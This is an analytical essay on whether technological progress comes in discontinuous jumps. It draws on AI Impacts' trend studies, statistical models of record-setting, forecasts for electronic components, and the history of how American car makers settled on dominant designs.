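The 1919 flight set a crossing record of 106 knots after aircraft gained enough range to compete with ships. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' aeroplane had been able to cross in 1903, its top speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity. If average speeds were used for both, it would probably not have been ahead at all.

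A threshold of this kind produces a jump when the new technology is improving faster than the old one on the quality that the record measures, but a shortfall in some other quality keeps it from competing until it is well ahead. The jump is bigger if this delay is longer.

The intercontinental ballistic missile is a stricter case, because its range and its speed are not separate qualities. An aeroplane can fly slowly and still go far. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown stone, and only a faster launch will carry it further. If it leaves the ground at 45 degrees, and if the curve of the Earth and the drag of the air are ignored, then

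range = v²/g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second, which works out at roughly 7,000 knots over the ground. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic in the 1950s was bound to beat the aircraft of the time by a huge margin.

The first successful intercontinental ballistic missile was the Soviet R-7, in August 1957. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts was unsure how fast it flew, and its estimate of a 500-year jump assumes about 10,000 knots. The uncertainty matters little, because *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the jump would fall below 100 years only if the missile had flown slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would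 have come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace points out that the jump was not inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aircraft, aircraft might have been just as fast by the time a rocket could cross the ocean. But rockets were visibly catching up, and the speed they needed for an ocean crossing followed from simple physics, so forecasters could have predicted this jump too.

### The Great Eastern and the choice of trend

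Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long data series for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. These are a fair substitute, because three years before the launch the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead by displacement, the weight of the ship.

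The warships' tonnage also fits a different curve, the hyperbola under which the navy's own jumps disappear:

tonnage = (1/(c·year + d))^(1/3)

The constants c and d come from the data. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls linearly to zero in about 1869, when tonnage becomes infinite. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the curve, depending on whether size is measured by tonnage or displacement.

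The low figure is partly a result of the curve's shape. A ship launched eleven years before the curve goes to infinity cannot be more than eleven years early. If Brunel had made his ship ten times larger, it would have scored almost the same. Later ships also did not follow the hyperbola. No one built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899, or one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901.

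In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere estimates the jump in length at about 40 years, close to the 41 years that other ships took to match the ship's length. Forty years best describes how far ahead of its time the ship turned out to be, though nobody could have calculated that figure in 1858.

The ship may also be weak evidence of a jump in technology. Brunel's iron structure was innovative, and wooden ships were close to the limit of their strength. But the Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, the passenger traffic to Asia that its owners expected never appeared, and it lost money for years before a new company used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Its size was evidence that investors would pay for such a ship once. Korzekwa similarly leaves many ship and building records out of his list of major advances because the methods and materials already existed and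 someone simply had the means and desire to build something large.

The choice of trend also affects the result for the 1919 flight. The speed record for liners rose from 18.6 knots in 1884, set by the Oregon, to about 26 knots in 1909, or 1.3% a year. At that rate, liners would have reached 106 knots in about 2013. The flight would then be 94 years early rather than 351, and would no longer count as a large discontinuity. A researcher could defend either this 25-year baseline or a longer one, and the shorter one isn't obviously better.

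### Where jumps were common

AI Impacts sorted its measures by what they describe. A *feature* is a good quality that is far from being the purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* is close to the purpose, such as the weight of cotton one person can clean in a day. It also separated products, which people use, from technical measures such as the brightness of a light source.

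| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities | Per trend | Large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

The trends behind the contrast between features and performance are not independent. Four overlapping measures of the height of structures each had at least five discontinuities, and two measures of the same warships had 17 between them, so these six trends account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities. A tower that breaks one height record will often break the others, so it is safer to say that buildings and ships advanced in jumps than that product features in general do.

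The pattern still has a plausible explanation. A builder can reach a record height by spending more or by giving up something else. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, but the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A measure of overall performance would include these drawbacks, so it would change less.

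The size of jumps may also depend on how much attention a record gets. While liner companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial prize for the fastest regular crossing, the record rose in small steps. Once aircraft held the record, fewer people seem to have pursued it, and the steps were larger. AI Impacts considers this weak evidence that jumps are more common on measures that people care less about. But the change from ships to aircraft happened at the same time, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

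Some famous advances caused no jump. Penicillin did not cause a discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had a drug effective enough to be nicknamed a "magic bullet". Korzekwa was often surprised that lesser-known improvements like this accounted for most of a supposed jump. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication links rose fairly smoothly, as did the collection's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition.

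### Jumps and faster growth

Artificial light is an example of the link between jumps and sharp changes in growth rate, which Grace saw in 14 of 15 trends. The record intensity grew by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s, when researchers produced extremely bright flashes by setting off explosives in argon. Over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly through lasers. Explosives also kept improving after 1945. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) puts the best explosive of 1960 at five million times the power of TNT, about a thousand times better than the first nuclear bombs.

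Korzekwa attributes this to the many easy improvements that the first version of a new device leaves undone, which people learn to make once they have the device. He says this pattern is less reliable than his rule about poor first versions. Computer hardware, for example, has improved at a very steady pace through several changes in the underlying technology.

The coincidence may also come partly from how the method measures discontinuities. Suppose that new records arrive every five years and that progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast, without any jump. The first record after the change contains 50 years of progress at the old rate, so the method scores it as 45 years early. Sharp rises in the growth rate will therefore tend to begin with a discontinuity.

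One way to separate the two is to measure each jump against the growth rate that followed it. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the trend in airspeed by 19 years, or about 300 miles per hour. That was less than two and a half years of progress at the new rate, so most of this discontinuity was the start of faster growth. With the superconductor of 1987, the record temperature rose from around 30 kelvin to more than 90 within about a year, which is some ten years of progress even at the new rate. Grace describes the link between jumps and growth rates as possibly important for forecasting, and checking all 14 trends this way would show how much of that link remains.

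### How far to trust the count

The biggest problem is the sample. AI Impacts (2019) gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching online for images of abrupt graphs, but had not fully investigated around fifty of them by the end. People suggest cases they have heard of, which are likely to be dramatic. Korzekwa adds that the researchers gave most attention to advances with a clear measure of progress, which may help explain why the collection contains so many heights, lengths and speeds.

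Once a technology is in the sample, the choice of measure can also determine whether it shows a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was far faster than a ship for a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts used, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea.

The calculation required several judgements. Researchers decided by eye whether a trend was linear or exponential and when a new trend had begun, and they reconsidered the trend at each new data point. They calculated the past rate from the first and last points of the chosen stretch instead of fitting a line to all of them, so one unusual record at either end can change the result. They also judged which discontinuities were robust, which cut the number from 88 to 20. Grace expects many small errors but says she would be surprised if a more careful study added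 or removed more than three of the ten events.

Early records are the least reliable. Columbus's second voyage appears to be 1,465 years ahead of the trend, probably because he knew where he was going and his first crossing had been slow. For crossings in the next three and a half centuries, the researchers relied mainly on a database of over 36,000 slave voyages, which yielded only three record crossings. The researchers suspected errors because all three were such outliers, and they did not look for discontinuities in that period.

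The researchers call the frequency of jumps they found a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies because of how they chose the trends. They may also have missed some jumps, since they studied some trends for only a short period, but the selection probably had a stronger effect on the frequency. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Grace's work in arguing that large jumps are rare in fields where people are trying hard to make progress.

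Progress also looks uneven in a broader sample of products. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million records of electronic components and found that, for 29 capabilities, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. But they count any gain of more than about 26% between observations as substantial, and a gain of that size can be far less than a century ahead of its trend.

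## Waiting times between records in science and industry

AI Impacts began with advances people remembered and had little information about attempts that broke no record. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, instead collected whole sequences of attempts, including failures. For each of about 6,700 tasks, they put every recorded solution in order and marked those that beat all earlier ones.

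| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Programming contests on very hard problems | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
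| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

The protein entries are proposed structures, judged by how well they fit the laboratory measurements. In the wheel experiments, chains of volunteers tried one after another to build a better wheel. Kaggle supplied 85% of the attempts, but Yin and Wang report the same three patterns in all nine domains.

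### Three patterns

Most waits between records are short, but a few are extremely long. Yin and Wang measured the number of further attempts until the next record, w, and found that its probability falls roughly as w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. If γ is 2, a wait of exactly 200 attempts is a hundredth as likely as a wait of exactly 20. The longer wait would be far rarer if every attempt had the same chance of success. Yin and Wang acknowledge that power laws are hard to establish from data, so they also measured the number of attempts since the last record as a share of all attempts so far. That share stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated, as a power law implies.

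They also found that the number of records after n attempts grows faster than ln n but more slowly than n. Independent random draws would give logarithmic growth, because the nth draw has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and these chances add up to about ln n. Growth in proportion to n would mean that every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

Finally, bursts of records tend to follow bursts, and the longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the next one usually takes. Tasks in the same domain also have very different numbers of records. If records came independently, the variance in their number could not exceed the average, but in the data the variance grows roughly as the square of the average.

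### Resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain all three patterns by combining two kinds of search. In their model, a solution has very many components, each with a random score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of these scores. With probability p, an innovator makes a *radical reset* and draws new scores for every component. Otherwise the innovator makes an *incremental refinement* by taking the best solution so far and redrawing the score of one component. Innovators redraw that component's score until it improves, then move on to the next component.

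The waiting times follow from a simple fact about random draws. If someone has made m draws, the chance that none of the next k beats the best of them is m/(m + k), because each of the m + k draws is equally likely to be the best. After n attempts there have been about pn resets, and the next w attempts will include about pw more. The chance that none of those resets succeeds is therefore n/(n + w). Let Q be the number of attempts since the last record. Innovators have spent about (1 − p)Q of them on the current component, so by the same reasoning the chance that refinement fails throughout the next w attempts is Q/(Q + w). A long wait requires both kinds of search to fail:

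P(W ≥ w) ≈ n/(n + w) × Q/(Q + w)

The value of p has cancelled out. For a task with 1,000 attempts so far, the formula gives these chances:

| Attempts since the last record | At least 10 more | At least 100 more | At least 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| 500 | 97% | 76% | 17% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, the three rows would be identical. In the model, a long period without success is a sign that the current component already has a high score and is hard to improve. A success moves the search to a new component, which is usually easier to improve, so records cluster.

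The same reasoning gives the number of records. A fresh component has a score from a single draw, so the chance that t further draws all fail to beat it is 1/(t + 1). Adding these chances from t = 0 to n − 1 gives an average wait of about ln n, if waits longer than n count as n. In n attempts there is therefore room for about n/ln n records. For n = 1,000, ln n is about 7 and n/ln n is about 145. Yin and Wang's fuller expression for the number of records, S, includes both kinds of search:

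S ≈ (1 − p)·n/ln n + p·ln n

They stress that the predictions do not depend on p, but this is true only of how fast the number of records grows. After 1,000 attempts, the expression gives about 131 records when 10% of attempts are resets and about 21 when 90% are.

Resets also affect the results much less than the paper's emphasis on the interplay of the two suggests. They add at most about 7 records per 1,000 attempts. Without them, the model still gives heavy-tailed waits, growth of n/ln n and longer waits after longer pauses. Resets mainly affect waits about as long as the whole history so far, where they steepen the power law from exponent 2 to exponent 3. Such waits are rare, which makes the data that could reveal radical innovation the hardest to measure.

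Another weakness is that the model assumes an unlimited supply of fresh components. In a real design with twenty parts, every part would eventually have improved several times, and refinement would then slow more sharply than the model predicts.

### Access to the best solution

Yin and Wang tested two predictions about who can refine the leading solution. In the early programming contests, everyone could see every entry. In later ones, the organisers hid entries for the first two days before disclosing them. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length, and the pace also picked up within single contests after disclosure. This supports the idea that refining other people's work speeds up record-setting. But anyone who can see the leading program can set a record with a tiny change to it, so progress may not have increased by the same factor.

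The model also predicts that in closed contests, where only the current leader can refine the best solution, the leader's chance of setting a new record on the nth attempt falls as 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls as 1/n. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, the leader's chance would halve and everyone else's would drop a hundredfold. Kaggle contests show roughly this pattern, though skill could explain part of it, since the leading team is probably better than average. The disclosure test is more convincing because disclosure changed access for everyone at once. Yin and Wang expect a similar gap between AI companies that release their models and those that keep them closed, but they did not test this.

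### What chance would produce

Some of these patterns could appear even if the search has no memory. Imagine a set of contests in which half are easy, with a 1-in-10 chance of a record at every attempt, and half are hard, with a 1-in-100 chance. If a contest's last record was 10 attempts ago, the contest is probably easy, and the expected wait for the next record is about 29 attempts. If the last record was 50 attempts ago, the contest is probably hard, and the expected wait is about 93. Longer waits therefore follow longer pauses across the set, although the chance of a record in each contest never changes. The number of records would also vary widely between contests.

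This mixture can't explain everything, because the number of records in it would grow in proportion to n. The wheel experiments are also less open to the objection, since the chains all worked on a similar problem. But each chain made only 25 attempts, too few to learn much about long waits.

A random walk, in which each attempt equals the previous one plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down, is a more serious rival. Majumdar and Ziff (2008), in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, proved that the average number of records after n steps approaches √(4n/π), whether the changes are all modest or occasionally enormous. For 1,000 steps, that is about 36 records, with a standard deviation of 27. The longest wait takes up about 63% of the series on average, compared with 62% for independent draws from a fixed distribution. A single stasis that covers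 most of a record's history is therefore weak evidence that anything held progress back.

Majumdar and Ziff's formulas also imply that, after a pause of Q steps, the chance of waiting at least w more steps for a record is about √(Q/(Q + w)). For ten more steps, the chance is 71% after a pause of 10 and 95% after a pause of 100. A random walk thus roughly reproduces all three of Yin and Wang's patterns, with no distinction between radical and incremental search. However, its waits follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, outside the range of 2 to 3 that Yin and Wang found, and its records accumulate more slowly than n/ln n.

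| Process | Records after 1,000 attempts | Increase when attempts reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | about 7 | 1.3 times |
| Random walk | about 36 | 3.2 times |
| Refinement alone | about 145 | 7.5 times |
| Constant chance | depends on the chance | 10 times |

The middle column alone can't distinguish the models, because Yin and Wang's formula also gives about 40 records if three quarters of attempts are resets. The last column is a better test, but growth between ln n and n fits both the random walk and the refinement model. Distinguishing those two requires the exact growth rate, which can only be measured in domains with thousands of attempts per task. The AI benchmarks average 27 attempts per task, so they can contribute little.

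Yin and Wang found poor solutions even late in a contest, so the entries don't look much like a random walk, but this alone does not rule out an underlying walk. *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (2013) notes that the square-root growth in the number of records persists when noise and measurement error blur the series. A walk with entries scattered around it would therefore still produce records at that rate.

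### What a count of records leaves out

Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, but the rate of attempts can change. Suppose researchers make 50 attempts in a field's first decade and 5,000 in its fifth. A wait of 100 attempts would last twenty years at the early rate and about ten weeks at the later one. A historian would see long stasis followed by rapid progress, even if the odds per attempt were the same throughout. Progress can also seem to stop because people have stopped trying.

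The count also leaves out the size of each record. A contest entry that improves the best score by a thousandth of a percent counts the same as an advance equal to centuries of earlier progress. Yin and Wang count superconductor records separately within 33 chemical families, which would miss much of the leap to ceramics in the 1980s, because a move from one family to another can appear only as the start of a new sequence.

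### Electronic components by year

M'Hamdi and Jeong measured both the size and the calendar timing of advances in electronic components, using the catalogues of two large distributors. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the value reached by the top 1% of each year's new products. They counted a year as an advance if this value exceeded the previous record by more than 26%, and they counted advances in consecutive years as one episode.

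Across the 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single observed year at that threshold, and the share stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds from a 12% gain to a doubling. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, compared with the third expected under perfectly steady growth.

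These figures look less striking when compared with what random advances would produce under the same rules. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider sample of 204 capabilities, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations were advances, or 11%. If advances occurred at random at that rate, 89% of episodes would last one year, because each advance would have only an 11% chance of being followed by another the next year. The 29 capabilities may have a higher rate, but chance would produce the 77.8% figure only if advances occurred in 22% of years. The data are consistent with advances that cluster slightly more than they would by chance, and do not show unusually short bursts.

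The 79.3% depends heavily on how M'Hamdi and Jeong chose the windows. Each must begin with a large gain, while the two following years can bring gains of any size. Even a process without stasis would therefore give the first year a large share. If every year's gain were drawn at random from the same exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones rare, and 11% of gains passed the threshold, the first year would supply just under 65% of the improvement in the selected windows. If gains were instead all-or-nothing and equal in size, the first year's share would rise to 89%, which places the observed figure between the two results.

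Recording only the best value so far also creates steps. If a capability improves by 5% a year, and one year's products happen to be 40% above that trend, the record jumps and then stays flat for about seven years while ordinary products catch up. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge this effect and say that anyone claiming a mechanism for punctuated change would first have to compare the data with models of smooth progress and of rare random events.

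M'Hamdi and Jeong tested the timing of advances against chance. The odds of an advance fell by about 9% with each year since the last one, which resembles Yin and Wang's finding that long pauses precede long waits. This decline was only weakly unusual compared with data in which advances were shuffled within each capability (p = 0.048). It was not unusual when they shuffled advances only within eight-year blocks, which allows for slow changes in the pace of innovation (p = 0.716). In these components, the link between the odds of an advance and the time since the last one may just reflect better and worse periods for a whole capability.

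### Forecasting the next advance

Most components are far behind the frontier. For the median capability, only 1.46% of components come within three quarters of the best value. M'Hamdi and Jeong asked whether changes among the components behind the frontier predict its next advance. Their basic model used four facts about the frontier's history. A fuller model added twenty measures of the components and their manufacturers, including how many manufacturers competed near the top and how quickly the runner-up was closing the gap.

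Both models were trained on earlier years and tested on each year from 2005 to 2023. The extra information in the fuller model made its forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. On average, it was 4 percentage points less likely than the simpler model to rank a year with an advance above a year without one. Two bad years account for part of this gap, but the fuller model still did worse on average without them. It was also overconfident. In 40 cases it gave an advance a chance of about 35%, but advances followed in only 10% of them.

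The basic model was not much use either. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.098, where lower is better. Forecasting an 11% chance for every capability every year would have scored 0.0975, though that exact rate could be known only in hindsight. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that data on prices, sales and the cost of switching components might help, but they had none.

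Older work on step-shaped progress was somewhat more successful at forecasting. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and, according to M'Hamdi and Jeong, found that progress looked more like steps than a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc lamps, then regained the lead through a large improvement.

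Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this idea into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It predicts how long performance will stay flat and how large the next step will be, learning from other technologies as well as the one in question. They applied it to 25 technologies and counted any improvement in the best commercial product as a step. Some of their estimates are:

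| Technology | Introduced | Average wait (years) | Typical step multiplies performance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1879 | 19.7 | 1.12 |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 1932 | 14.0 | 1.31 |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| Inkjet printing | 1975 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Fibre optics | 1977 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Optical storage | 1982 | 10.8 | 3.6 |

Magnetic storage had a step every fifteen months, so its progress would look almost smooth on a chart covering several decades. Incandescent lamps had long periods of stasis, but the steps that ended them were small. Across all 25 technologies, longer waits were associated with smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32). This is evidence against the idea that progress builds up during a pause and then arrives all at once, although optical storage combined long waits with large steps.

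Sood and colleagues then forecast the last five years of each series. With only past performance as input, Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. But a forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, lower than every smooth curve they tried. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies cut Step And Wait's logarithmic error to 0.13 but raised its median percentage error from 5% to 7%, compared with 6% for the no-change forecast. Over five years, much of the model's advantage over smooth curves may come from predicting that most technologies will stay unchanged for a while.

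These histories also raise a problem for Yin and Wang's model of radical innovation, in which a radical design gets one chance to beat the leader and innovators refine only the leader. Inkjet printers performed worse than any other printing technology when they appeared, and came to dominate the market through frequent improvements. Flat LCD screens first overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took a decisive lead in 2001. Both cases fit Korzekwa's observation that first versions are usually close to useless. People kept refining both designs while they were behind, and a count of overall records does not include that work.

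## American car makers and the settling of designs

The American car industry has become a standard example of a technology that suddenly took many forms and then consolidated. Historians have listed hundreds of makes, including many that lasted only a year or two. These lists give a fuller history than records of the best performance, which can't show how many rival designs competed or how most of them ended.

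### The rise and fall in the number of firms

Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, used a list of makes on public sale between 1895 and 1966 to identify the 725 firms that produced them. Entry peaked at 82 new firms in 1907, and the number of firms in business peaked at 272 in 1909. The total then fell steadily, apart from a brief recovery around 1920, to nine in 1941. Only 15 firms entered from 1923 to 1966.

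The car market grew strongly during much of this decline, but a few firms took most of the growth. Ford and General Motors made 38% of the industry's cars in 1911 and more than 60% in the 1920s. After 1930, those two and Chrysler made over 80%.

The date of the peak depends on which firms are counted. Klepper's count comes closer to measuring how many people tried to make cars. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, includes only firms that took part for at least five years, so his count comes closer to measuring how many built a lasting business. It peaks at 75 in 1923, fourteen years after Klepper's. Nearly a third of those 75 firms left or merged within two years.

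Neither count shows a radiation in the strict sense, which requires descent from a common ancestor. Klepper sorted the 725 firms by background. Of these, 120 were existing businesses from other industries, such as carriage making, and people who had run firms in related industries founded another 108. People who had already worked for or founded a car firm started 145, and founders with less relevant experience started the remaining 352. So only a fifth of the firms had a documented parent within the industry.

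The growth of car making around Detroit more closely resembles an evolutionary radiation. Almost no car makers operated in the area before 1901, but by 1935 it had more than half of the surviving firms. Offshoots of earlier car firms made up 48% of entrants there, compared with 15% elsewhere, and 50 of the 54 Detroit-area offshoots came from parent firms in the same area. Klepper traces Detroit's dominance to four successful early firms and their descendants.

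### From steam, electricity and petrol to one layout

A buyer in 1905 could choose a car powered by steam, electricity or petrol, with three or four wheels and an open cab or a closed carriage. By the early 1970s, according to *The Evolution of Technology*, American manufacturers had settled on one general layout, with a large water-cooled V-8 petrol engine at the front, rear-wheel drive and an automatic transmission. Their cars differed mostly in styling. Ford made 15 sizes of one basic V-8 between 1958 and 1970.

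Makers settled the design in stages, choosing first the fuel and then the arrangement of cylinders before refining materials and smaller parts. They later reopened some of these choices. Four-cylinder engines dominated Ford's range from 1910 to 1932, and after a long transition the overhead-valve V-8 dominated it from 1947 to 1970. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) attributes such sequences to differences in how many of a product's functions each part affects. A change to a part that affects many functions will probably damage at least one of them, so engineers tend to leave such parts alone once they work, while other parts keep changing.

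European manufacturers never converged in the same way, and their engines, suspensions and transmissions stayed diverse into the 1970s. Britain taxed horsepower, which favored engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes, and France had a 90% tariff on cars in 1931. In the 1920s one American in five owned a car, compared with one German in 56, and European buyers cared more about performance than about cheap basic transport. Much of the diversity outlasted the trade barriers, so differences in taste probably mattered as well as policy. A common layout did emerge among small, low-priced cars, the part of the European market most like the American one.

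### Car models as a fossil record

In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the variety of models with a method that palaeontologists use for species. Their data covered 3,575 car and truck models produced by 172 makers between 1896 and 2014. They treated each model's first year as its origin and its last as its extinction, then estimated how many models appeared and disappeared each year relative to the number on sale.

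The origination and extinction rates both fell about fourfold over the whole period. Origination dropped most clearly around 1933 and 1984, and extinction around 1935 and 1960. Since the 1980s more models have disappeared than appeared. By 2014 the yearly rates were 0.103 for origination and 0.118 for extinction. With 135 models on sale, that means about 14 new models and 16 discontinued ones a year, and an average model life of eight and a half years.

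To find out what drove these rates, Gjesfjeld and colleagues compared three possible influences: oil prices, economic growth and the number of models already on sale, which they used as a measure of competition. In the best-fitting version, the origination rate was

λ = λ₀·e^(γD)

where D is the number of models and γ is the strength of its effect. Extinction followed the same formula with its own constants. The number of models explained the data far better than either oil prices or economic growth, and Gjesfjeld and colleagues conclude that competition was the main control on variety.

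The estimates support that conclusion only in part. For origination, γ was −2.3, so fewer new models appeared when the market was crowded, as expected under competition. But for extinction it was −2.1, so models also disappeared less often when the market was crowded. If rivals were pushing one another out, extinction should have risen. The comparison also did not include a simple trend over time. If models accumulated for most of the century while turnover slowed for some other reason, such as the rising cost of launching a new car, the number of models would still fit the turnover rates well.

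The data, which came from eBay's search tool for car parts, are also incomplete. They include 172 makers for the whole period, while Klepper counted 272 in 1909 alone. Many short-lived early firms must be missing, probably because few people need parts for their cars. Palaeontologists estimate how much of the fossil record is missing, but Gjesfjeld and colleagues treated their dates as complete. They may therefore have underestimated the early burst and the failures that followed it.

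A model is also just a name on a car, so we can learn little about engineering by counting models. The number of firms began to fall around 1909, while the sustained loss of models began about 75 years later, long after the engineering had become standard. Firms, models and engineering all went through "burst and consolidation", but at very different times.

Gjesfjeld and colleagues also made a forecast from data on 47 hybrid and plug-in electric models sold worldwide since 1996, of which 28 were still in production in 2014. Each year, 0.253 new models appeared and 0.123 disappeared per existing model. At those rates, the 28 models would have become about 200 in fifteen years. Michael Alfaro, a biologist on the team, predicted in *Technique from biology helps explain the evolution of the American car* (2016) that electric and hybrid models would multiply for 15 to 20 years and then consolidate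 around a few dominant ones. The electric data showed no sign of a slowdown, and a constant-rate model fit them slightly better. The predicted slowdown came from assuming that electric cars would respond to crowding as petrol cars had.

### The cycle of breakthrough and dominant design

In the 1970s, William Abernathy and James Utterback used the history of the car industry to develop the idea of a *dominant design*, the product layout that most producers adopt after a period of competing designs. In the early phase they describe, nobody knows which qualities buyers will value most. Small firms with general-purpose tools try very different products and change them often. As experience accumulates, one design combines earlier innovations in a way that suits most buyers, and competitors have to imitate it or leave the market. The remaining firms then compete mainly on price, so they invest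 in special machinery that makes this design cheaply.

Machinery built for one design makes later changes expensive. Between 1905 and 1909, Ford tried five engines in a workshop of skilled craftsmen, and the result was the Model T. Ford eventually built about 15 million Model T engines. When it replaced the car with the Model A, it had to close its production facilities for nine months, scrap many machines and buy 4,500 new ones, and it lost its market lead to General Motors.

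Progress within a dominant design can still be large. Between 1909 and 1955, manufacturers cut the price of a 60-watt light bulb from $1.60 to 20 cents and raised its light output by 175%, without fundamentally changing the bulb. A dollar spent on bulbs therefore bought 22 times as much light, an improvement of about 7% a year even before allowing for inflation.

In 1990 Anderson and Tushman turned this one-way progression into a repeating cycle in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*. A breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which many designs compete. A dominant design ends that era, and small improvements follow until another breakthrough starts the cycle again. They tested the idea on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Their main results were:

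- A single standard generally followed a breakthrough, unless patents interfered.
- The breakthrough itself never became the standard.
- Dominant designs lagged behind the best technical performance of their time.
- Sales peaked only after a dominant design had emerged.
- Most technical progress came during the eras of ferment.

Anderson and Tushman also expected newcomers to set the standard when a breakthrough made existing skills obsolete, and established firms to set it when the breakthrough built on those skills. They found that the type of firm that set the standard did depend on the type of breakthrough.

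The design that wins a market may lag behind the frontier and never hold a performance record, which matters to anyone who follows those records. The DC-3, a 1930s airliner, was the cheapest to run of the large, fast, long-range planes, though it was not the largest, fastest or longest-range aircraft of its day. Airlines relied on refinements of it until jets arrived in the 1950s, and those refinements halved the cost of carrying a passenger one mile.

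The result about technical progress is less certain. Light bulbs and the DC-3 improved a great deal, at least in cost, after their designs had settled. Three industries are too few to show which pattern is typical.

### What caused the shakeout

If dominant designs cause firms to fail, the number of firms should peak at about the time a dominant design appears. The car industry's apparent fit with this prediction is weak evidence of a cause, because researchers have proposed two dates for the peak and several candidates for the dominant design. Klepper's peak, in 1909, coincides with the Model T, which Utterback calls a dominant design. Utterback's peak, in 1923, is close to the spread of the closed steel body, which he and Fernando Suarez later identified as the dominant design.

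Klepper's explanation needs no dominant design. In his model a firm's cost per car is

cost = c − a·g(r) + ε

where c is a cost common to all firms, r is the firm's spending on research, a is its skill at research, and ε is bad luck. The function g rises with spending but with diminishing returns. Research here includes any effort to improve the product or the way of making it.

Large firms gain more from research because they can spread its cost over more cars. If a project costs $10,000 and saves $5 a car, a firm that sells 500 cars a year loses $7,500 on it in the first year, while a firm that sells 20,000 gains $90,000. Klepper assumes that rivals can copy every improvement after one period, but by then the large firm can afford the next project. Firms also grow gradually because rapid expansion is expensive, so those that started early tend to stay ahead. As they expand, the price falls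 relative to the common cost c. Eventually even a skilled newcomer can't profit at the small size at which it must begin, so entry stops while the weakest firms continue to leave.

If a single event caused the shakeout, early entrants should have an advantage only while they are young, whereas Klepper's model predicts that the advantage appears at older ages. He compared firms that entered in 1895–1904, 1905–1909 and 1910–1966, and found that their survival rates were similar until about age seven. After that, the earliest entrants survived best and the latest worst. This is better evidence than the timing of the peak, but it doesn't prove that research was the source of the advantage, since established dealers or loyal customers could also have protected early firms.

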